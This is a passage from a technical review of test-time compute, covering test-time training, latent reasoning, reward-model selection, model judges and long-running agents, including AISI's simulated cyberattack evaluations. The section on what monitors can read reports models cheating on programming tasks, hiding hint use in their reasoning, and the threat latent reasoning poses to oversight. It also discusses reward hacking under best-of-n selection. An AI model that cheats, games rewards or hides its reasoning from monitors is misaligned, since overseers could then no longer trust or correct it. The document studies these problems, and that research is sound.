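| 10 | 93% | 1% |

A vote among the original model's answers would also have been wrong, but that model still gave the right answer once in six attempts, so a verifier could have picked it out. After ten rounds, the right answer has almost disappeared, and the model appears very confident in its wrong answer.

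Three papers try to break this cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can correct a false majority before it earns a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of answers to one winner discards useful information, and that on hard questions the winner may reflect a systematic bias. Only the first uses evidence from outside the model, so it seems the best protection against errors the model makes consistently.

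### Training on one open problem

Some problems have no known best answer, but a program can score each attempt, for example by measuring how long a piece of code takes to run. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one such problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts. A rule like AlphaZero's selects earlier solutions for the model to start from, but it values each solution by the best score reached from it instead of the average. After each round, reinforcement learning updates a LoRA adapter.

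Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best attempt matters. Each attempt a with score R(a) therefore gets the weight

w(a) = exp(β × R(a)) ÷ average of exp(β × R) over the attempts,

and training makes the attempt likelier if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below. Suppose three attempts score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. At β = 2 the weights are 0.77 and 1.70. At β = 10 they are 0.07 and 3.79, so the model learns almost entirely from the best attempt. The program adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one stops distinguishing small improvements later.

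Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which was responsible for its results. They had each version try to write the fastest code for an operation used in protein-structure prediction, giving each 25,600 attempts.

| Method | Fastest code (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Training, starting from earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| No training, starting from earlier solutions | 2,061 |
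| Training, always starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |

Training alone gave almost no improvement. Building on earlier solutions gave most of the improvement, and training then cut the remaining time by about 40 per cent. These appear to be single runs, and the gap between the first two rows is small enough that another run might close it.

TTT-Discover also improved the best known bound on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. Independent sampling from the same model reached 0.380906, more than a third of that improvement. On another inequality and a second coding task, the method did not beat the best existing results.

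A run cost about 500 dollars, roughly 5,000 times what Claude Opus 5.5 cost per competition problem in the test by Yang and colleagues. That is a low price for a new mathematical result but far too much for an everyday question. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a smaller run, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 384 attempts, that still took about 32 hours on one graphics processor. The method also needs a graded score, because if attempts can only pass or fail and all of them fail, the model has nothing to learn from.

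### Notes instead of new weights

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept the search of TTT-Discover and of a similar system but replaced the training with written notes. The model regularly summarises which coding mistakes to avoid and which ideas improved the score, and later attempts receive the relevant notes in their prompts. (Niu and colleagues count such an external memory as part of a model's state, so on their definition this is still learning at test time.)

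With notes, the system beat the published test-time training scores on all five mathematical tasks. In the runs with Qwen3-8B, it used 83 to 85 per cent less compute than training did. On one inequality, it used 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for training.

Luck may explain some of the score differences, because they are small and Liu and colleagues compared their own runs with figures from the original papers. Training also did not always help. With Qwen3-8B, plain search with neither notes nor training scored 1.505242 on that inequality against 1.50525 for training, which is a tie. Training beat plain search on most of the other tasks, and on this inequality too with the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

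By contrast, *HarnessTTT* (2026) supports updating weights. It trains one model to write the programs that guide a second, frozen model through a task. With the same number of attempts, updating the first model's weights reached good results sooner than updating its context. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) similarly trains an 8-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas, which a larger frozen model, GLM-5.2, carries out. In such designs, only the small model needs training. It is therefore still unclear whether weights or notes store experience better, but notes take less compute to try first.

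### Feeding hidden states back

Each time a model writes a token, it reduces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in its last hidden state to a single choice from its vocabulary. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that skips this step by feeding the last hidden state back in as the next input. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to writing words.

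The model first learned from full written solutions. Each later stage of training replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts, until no written steps remained. The table shows the results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the average number of tokens or thoughts it generated in brackets.

| Test | Written steps | Coconut | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) | 16.5% (2) |
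| Finding a route through linked facts (ProsQA) | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) | 76.7% (8) |

On ProsQA, the hidden states seem to let the model keep several routes open, whereas a written step commits it to one. On mathematics, Coconut used a third as many passes through the network as written chains of thought, so the comparison is not at equal compute, and its accuracy was almost 9 points lower. The written chains were already so short that cutting them to a third saves little compute. Coconut's gain over answering directly was also smaller on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

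CODI, a 2025 method from Shen, Yan and colleagues, trains the model to match its own written reasoning more closely. It performed about as well as written steps on GSM8K, again with GPT-2. GSM8K problems are much simpler than the competition mathematics on which reasoning models write thousands of tokens.

### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that uses extra compute by passing its hidden state repeatedly through the same block of layers before it produces each token. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number after training. More loops improved accuracy, especially in mathematics, until the gains levelled off.

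At 32 loops, Huginn does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. The same arithmetic would let an ordinary 3.5-billion-parameter model write about 14 tokens. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether loops could replace written steps on grade-school mathematics. Extra loops helped only marginally, and Huginn did far better when it wrote out its reasoning.

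Later in 2025, a team led by ByteDance trained looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn used. With four loops, the models matched ordinary models several times their size on many tests. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so looping mainly saves memory. The evidence so far suggests that looping works well for improving small models but is a poor substitute for a long chain of thought.

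### Small recursive puzzle solvers

The most striking scores came from networks that cannot process English text. Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, has 27 million parameters. One part updates its hidden state quickly and another slowly, and an outer loop feeds the result back in to refine the answer. Sapient reported 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC benchmark, and attributed this score to the two-speed design, which it modelled on the brain.

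ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, measured HRM at 32 per cent on its semi-private set and then tested which parts of the model produced its score. An ordinary transformer of similar size did about as well, so the hierarchy mattered little. Going from one round of the outer loop to eight roughly doubled the score on the public puzzles, and most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. HRM had also trained on transformed copies of the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles. In effect, much of its score came from test-time training, as in the work of Akyürek and colleagues.

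Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung drew the natural conclusion in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network with 7 million parameters. Given a puzzle x, a draft answer y and a hidden state z, it repeats

z ← f(x, y, z), several times, then y ← f(y, z),

for up to 16 rounds. It scored about 45 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 40 per cent in ARC Prize's own test. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a controlled study of TRM and another ARC solver, again stresses how much training the model gets, both beforehand and on the test puzzles.

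TRM does this with a tiny fraction of a language model's parameters, but it must be trained separately for each family of puzzles, and the trained network can do nothing else. Its repeated refinement works very well on small grids with exact rules, though nobody has yet shown that it works on open-ended problems.

### What a monitor can read

Written reasoning lets people or other programs check what a model is planning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a monitor to detect when a model cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions.

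If a model reasoned in hidden states, people would lose the ability to read its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that latent reasoning models may not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They ask developers to weigh this loss when choosing an architecture. The choice between weights and notes raises a similar issue, since a person can read the notes kept by Liu and colleagues but not a LoRA adapter.

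Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. When Anthropic put hints into questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Latent reasoning would remove this record, which is a flawed but currently useful safeguard.

Researchers can decode some latent reasoning by finding which vocabulary tokens a hidden state most resembles. In one Coconut example, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The first continuous thought resembled "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3), both sensible first steps. The same method recovered CODI's expected intermediate results on 97 per cent of one-step problems, 84 per cent of two-step ones and 75 per cent of three-step ones. Lu and colleagues found much less decodable reasoning in Huginn, where the results depended heavily on which layer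 they decoded and how.

The better figures probably overstate how well the method works in general. Coconut and CODI learned by compressing written solutions, so their hidden steps have a clear counterpart in words, and the researchers knew which numbers to look for. A monitor for deception would have no such targets, and latent reasoning learned through reinforcement learning would have no written version to stay close to. The downward trend over just three steps is also a bad sign for problems that need hundreds.

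## What does extra compute achieve when no program can check the answer?

A model can write a hundred essays as easily as a hundred proofs, but picking the best essay is harder because a program can't test essays or take a majority vote among them. Advice, research ideas and plans have the same problem, and none comes with public examples like those Yang and colleagues used to choose programs. The quality of such work is also a matter of degree, so measuring coverage requires someone to decide how good is good enough.

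### Picking the most typical answer

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, had the model pick the answer instead of counting votes. Their system samples several answers, usually eight, puts them all in one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the others. In one example, the answer had to be a list, and no two samples gave the same list. The model chose the one whose items appeared most often in the others.

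On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat falsehoods, asking for the most consistent of eight answers instead of picking one at random raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9 to 67.7 per cent for Google's PaLM 2 and from 80.6 to 82.5 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human ratings scored the answers. For summaries of government reports, a measure of word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 38.5 to 40.2. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised it to 42.4, although some of that gain may come from longer summaries being more likely to include the expected words.

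Summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five samples, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble reading such a long prompt and counting the answers in it. They recommend about eight samples.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) avoids the long prompt by training the model to represent each answer as a set of numbers. A program then compares these to find the answer that agrees best with the rest. This adds at most 0.9 per cent to the running time, and on average across 11 benchmarks it beat both ordinary voting and the prompt-based method. *ModeX* (2026) also needs no separate judge, but it is weak evidence about essays because two of the three "open-ended" tasks in its tests were programming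 and mathematics.

All these methods favour the typical answer. That helps when errors are scattered, as in factual questions, but it can discard a research idea that appears only once in a hundred samples, which may be the only original one.

### Best-of-n with a preference model

To find the best answer instead of the most typical one, a system needs a score. Developers usually get it from a reward model, which they train on pairs of answers where someone has marked the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores r:

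P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead means 88 per cent. The system then uses these scores for best-of-n selection.

When a reward model picks the best of 16 answers, its choice will score higher than another answer from the language model 94 per cent of the time. This is because each of the 17 answers is equally likely to score highest, so the extra one does so only 1 time in 17. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate for the best of n answers can be no higher than n/(n + 1). But this win rate is judged by the same reward model that chose the answer, and random scores would produce the same result, so a fair evaluation has to use a different judge.

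A second formula limits how far best-of-n can move a model from its usual behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become and averages it over the answers the system now gives. Let u be an answer's rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n makes that answer n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average of log u over the winning answers is −1/n, so

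KL divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score (n = 16) shifts the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Each further doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats.

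Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact for essays, because the model hardly ever writes the same text twice. Developers like the method partly because of this bound, since a small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its other abilities.

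### When harder selection makes answers worse

Like any learned verifier, a reward model makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers that it overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect on answer quality. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the selected answers with the gold one.

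As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in real quality followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The table uses made-up values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the curve.

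| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in real quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90 per cent of the largest possible gain, and each sample beyond 150 makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher real quality. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance.

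Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a score is quality plus a bell-shaped error that varies as much as quality does, half of any lead in the score reflects better quality on average, so higher-scoring answers still tend to be better. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which errors do cause a fall. If most errors are small but a few are enormous, the top-scoring answer in a large sample almost always has an enormous error and is no better than an average answer. If errors are also larger for bad answers than for good ones, the top-scoring answer can be worse than one picked at random.

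Gui and colleagues note that standard tests of reward models average over all answers, whereas best-of-n depends on the few with the highest scores. With 64 samples, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 per cent by score nearly half the time. A flaw that affects only those answers has little effect on a benchmark average or on best-of-4.

They then looked for the fall in real data. It was rare across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question, and occurred only in programming. In a separate test of 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, none of four reward models showed a clear fall when given the question. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 6 points lower at 256. These results are reassuring about small budgets, but they are only indirect evidence about essays because all the tasks had checkable answers.

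Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They argue that real quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so a developer can find the best n on a sample of answers of known quality and stop there. Gui and colleagues' theorem, however, guarantees a single peak only if real quality rises and falls at most once as the score increases.

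More preference data postpones the fall in quality, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 labelled pairs, evaluating 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each. The largest gain in quality grew linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. A 500-fold increase in pairs, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted the data for the smallest reward model almost as well, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns. Both experiments used a model as the standard of quality, so they measure how well a small model imitates a larger one, and real readers may react differently.

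### Judges that write their criteria first

An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so only a judge that writes out its reasoning can benefit from extra rounds. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a judge at DeepSeek from a 27-billion-parameter Google model. For each question, it writes a list of criteria, then a critique of every answer against them, then a score from 1 to 10 for each. The system runs this process several times in parallel and adds up each answer's scores. If three rounds give one answer 8, 6 and 7 and another 7, 8 and 8, the second wins by 23 to 21. Another model can filter out poor critiques before the scores are added.

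Asking an untrained judge to write its own criteria did not help. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1 per cent without criteria and 75.9 per cent with its own. It scored 77.8 per cent when Liu and colleagues kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts. They therefore trained their judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when it gave its top score to the answer that people preferred and −1 otherwise.

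One study tested up to 32 rounds of judging and found that more rounds could improve the verdicts more than a larger model did. The study measured how well the judge agreed with known preferences, and better judging need not improve the final answers by the same amount. General-purpose judges are still far from reliable. GPT-4o scored 86.7 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but only 67.1 per cent on a set of human preferences where guessing would score about 50.

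### Tournaments of ideas

Judging which of two research proposals is better is often easier than giving either a mark out of ten. A tournament uses only such comparisons. A knockout between 16 candidates takes 15 matches, or 120 if every candidate meets every other. To win a knockout, the best candidate has to win four matches in a row, so a judge that is right in 67 per cent of matches would pick it only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice. Having each candidate play more matches reduces the effect of a single wrong verdict.

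Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, runs a tournament between scientific hypotheses. Some copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, others review them using web searches, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs, partly by simulating a scientific debate. The results give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. Other agents rewrite the hypotheses and summarise patterns among the winners and among the losers, and the cycle repeats.

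Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal periods and found that, across 203 research goals, ratings of the system's hypotheses kept rising from the first period to the last. On 15 difficult goals written by seven biomedical experts, the system's ratings eventually overtook those of the experts' best guesses and of models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and showed no sign of levelling off. Some newer reasoning models came fairly close with much less compute. But the ratings come from the system's own judge, so they would also rise if the hypotheses were improving only by that judge's standards.

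Laboratory tests are stronger evidence that some of the ideas were good. The system suggested existing drugs that killed leukaemia cells in a dish, and its explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a research group's unpublished finding. Gottweis and colleagues did no laboratory tests of hypotheses from shorter runs, so we can't tell from these successes how much the extra compute contributed.

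### Biases of model judges

Hariri and colleagues give two examples of judge bias, a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order of the answers, which need different remedies. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each round so that no answer always benefits from its position. Gottweis and colleagues found that having the judge simulate a debate also reduced the effect of order. Universal self-consistency seems less sensitive to order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the answers in five different ways, its results hardly changed, perhaps because spotting agreement is easier than judging quality.

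Shuffling does not remove a judge's bias toward longer answers. Suppose quality and length are independent, and a judge's score is quality plus half of length, both measured in standard deviations. The answer this judge picks from 16 is then about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.8 for an unbiased judge, but it is also 0.8 standard deviations longer. More verdicts from the same judge would not remove this bias. Fluent writing causes a similar problem. Gui and colleagues cite a benchmark in which fluent reasoning steps with deliberate errors could still score highly.

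### Gains that people have judged

Gottweis and colleagues also gave experts hypotheses for 11 biomedical problems without saying which AI system had written them. The experts rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact, and preferred them overall. This is better evidence than the automated ratings, but 11 problems is a small sample. A system only as good as its rival would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11 per cent of the time. The systems also differed in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of extra compute.

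In OpenAI's test of GPT-5 Pro, which used roughly a hundred times as many prompts, experts preferred it to the standard thinking model about two-thirds of the time. By the n/(n + 1) formula, choosing the better of two answers would achieve the same rate if the judge shared the experts' taste perfectly. GPT-5 Pro probably uses far more compute than that, which suggests that much of it is wasted through imperfect selection or similar attempts. Some of the prompts may have had checkable answers.

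Human judges often disagree with each other. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated 100 pieces of creative writing. Their agreement was 0.23 for craft and 0.04 for originality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correlation between automated scores and the average human rating was also lower for originality (0.44) than for craft (0.62).

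The study still found a clear difference by averaging over 50 pairs of texts. In each pair, the model wrote one text after receiving all its instructions at once and the other after receiving them bit by bit. People rated the first kind 0.46 points higher for craft, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.67. If sampling more essays and choosing the best raised ratings by half as much, researchers would need roughly 200 pairs to measure the gain with the same relative precision.

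## Does extra compute help agents on long tasks?

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, editing files or searching the web, until it has finished a job. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that calls the model repeatedly so that it can reason, act and observe the result. A larger compute budget lets an agent work for longer, which has greatly raised success rates on some tasks.

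### Where an agent's tokens go

An agent can use extra compute to think longer before each action, take more actions, restart the task, or hand parts of it to sub-agents, which are copies of a model with their own instructions. It also uses tokens to reread its earlier work, because the model has no memory between calls and the harness sends it the record so far each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record, the fiftieth call reads 100,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together read 2.55 million, although only 100,000 of those are new.

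Providers store the computations for text the model has already read, which makes re-reading much cheaper. Token budgets usually still count the re-read text. *When Agents Slow Down*, a 2026 study that gives agents 100 million tokens per task, counts these stored tokens because the context window limits how much one step can read, so the totals with and without them grow in proportion. A budget of 50 million tokens therefore affects the number of steps more than the amount of reasoning. If the agent's record averages 70,000 tokens, the budget allows about 700 steps.

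On a long task, the transcript eventually becomes too long for the context window. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part of the transcript. Sub-agents also help, because each has its own context window and reports back only its findings.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Sampling many answers and keeping the best works only if the rejected attempts have no lasting effects. If an agent emails the wrong customer or deletes the only copy of a file, its next attempt starts from the situation the first one created. This is why Yang and colleagues had models choose among plans in the app tasks. A plan is harder to judge than a finished attempt because it doesn't show how the app or website will respond. Agents can make repeated attempts when they work on a copy, as they can with most software and with simulated computer networks.

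### Larger budgets in simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has measured some of the clearest gains from extra compute. It sets agents short hacking exercises and longer simulated attacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve a further 8 per cent or so of the exercises. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points, so the results again formed a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. At the higher limit, a run cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work and recovered badly from failures.

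The longer test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, so real networks may be harder to attack.

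AISI also compared the tokens agents needed with the time people needed on 78 of its own exercises and 211 software tasks. Tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long takes 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that, 80 per cent of the time, the best current models can complete tasks that take people about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest exercise in the set takes 12 hours.

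### One long run or several short ones

Suppose an agent solves 5 per cent of a set of tasks with 2 million tokens per task and 30 per cent with 50 million. If every short run had an independent 5 per cent chance on every task, 25 short runs would solve 72 per cent with the same 50 million tokens, more than the long run. But if each task needs a roughly fixed amount of work, the 25 short runs would keep solving the same 5 per cent. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found something much closer to the second case in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The number of tokens a task takes varies little between successful runs, at least on a logarithmic scale.

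McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested this more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, five times on each task, with budgets well above the usual ones and compaction switched on. The models could submit unlimited answers, and a task counted as solved if any was right, so the figures measure coverage. The first three tests in the table let the agent use tools in an environment that persists between steps, while the last two are question sets without tools.

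| Test | Usual limit, raised to | Gain from higher limit (points) | One run at the higher limit | Ten runs sharing that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
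| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten separate runs help a lot on the two question sets but only a little on the agent tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens, since each run needs enough tokens to get through the task. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though 12 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

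Tokens matter in software tasks, even though raising the usual limits brings only small gains. Those limits are already high, and AISI found gains of about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Above 10 million, the agents mostly stopped using their budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90 per cent of the runs that received no feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

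### Research agents

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research agent's accuracy rose steadily with more compute. One would expect this when an agent can keep searching and recognise the answer once it finds it.

Searches also divide easily among sub-agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 that sends out several sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single Opus 4 agent. However, Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using nearly four times the tokens.

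Testing agents with large compute budgets is expensive. Epoch AI limited its agents to 300 dollars or 72 hours per problem in its FrontierMath runs on Erdős problems, and the runs still cost over 220,000 dollars in total.

### Where extra compute did not help

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared reasoning-effort settings across 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. This is compatible with AISI's results, because the effort setting mainly changes how long a model thinks before each step, whereas AISI changed how much work the model could do in total. That extra work can include opening a file the agent hasn't read, which is more informative than thinking longer about what the file contains.

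Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on a mixture of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Neither longer runs nor repeated attempts helped much. In long runs, performance suffered as the record of the run grew. When agents made several attempts, they could not reliably tell which one was right.

Agents may also use extra compute on the wrong thing. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a 2026 study of agents that try to improve another model by training it further, compared two set-ups, one of which used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the other. The extra tokens helped on the easier benchmarks, mostly early on. On the harder ones, the agent kept refining its initial strategy and did not find a better one. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, likewise expects agents' gains from extra spending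 to flatten sooner than people's on most current tasks.

### The half-life model

METR sums up an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates that time for each task and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

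An agent with a two-hour horizon may almost never complete a full day's work, even though a day's work is a series of shorter jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time, and never recovers from one. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive element:

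chance of success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance. With a half-life of 2 hours, an agent completes an 8-hour task 0.5⁴ = 6.25 per cent of the time. If it can start afresh after each failure and a perfect check recognises success, five attempts raise this to 1 − 0.9375⁵, or 28 per cent. High reliability is possible only on very short tasks, about 39 minutes for 80 per cent and under 2 minutes for 99.

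The model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task,

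chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

This is the half-life model if κ is 1, and the hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis and put the typical value for agents at about 0.6. The table compares the predictions for a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours.

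| Length of task | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 12% |

On this curve, at least one of five independent attempts at the 8-hour task would succeed 68 per cent of the time instead of 28, but that is probably too optimistic. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose the half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and just under 5 hours on the other half. The combined 50 per cent horizon is 2 hours, and success at 8 hours is 16 per cent, well above the 6.25 per cent that a single 2-hour half-life would give, although the failure rate never changes within any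 task. If every task had that 16 per cent chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 58 per cent of the time. With the mixture, the figure is only 44 per cent, because most of the repeats go to tasks the agent nearly always fails.

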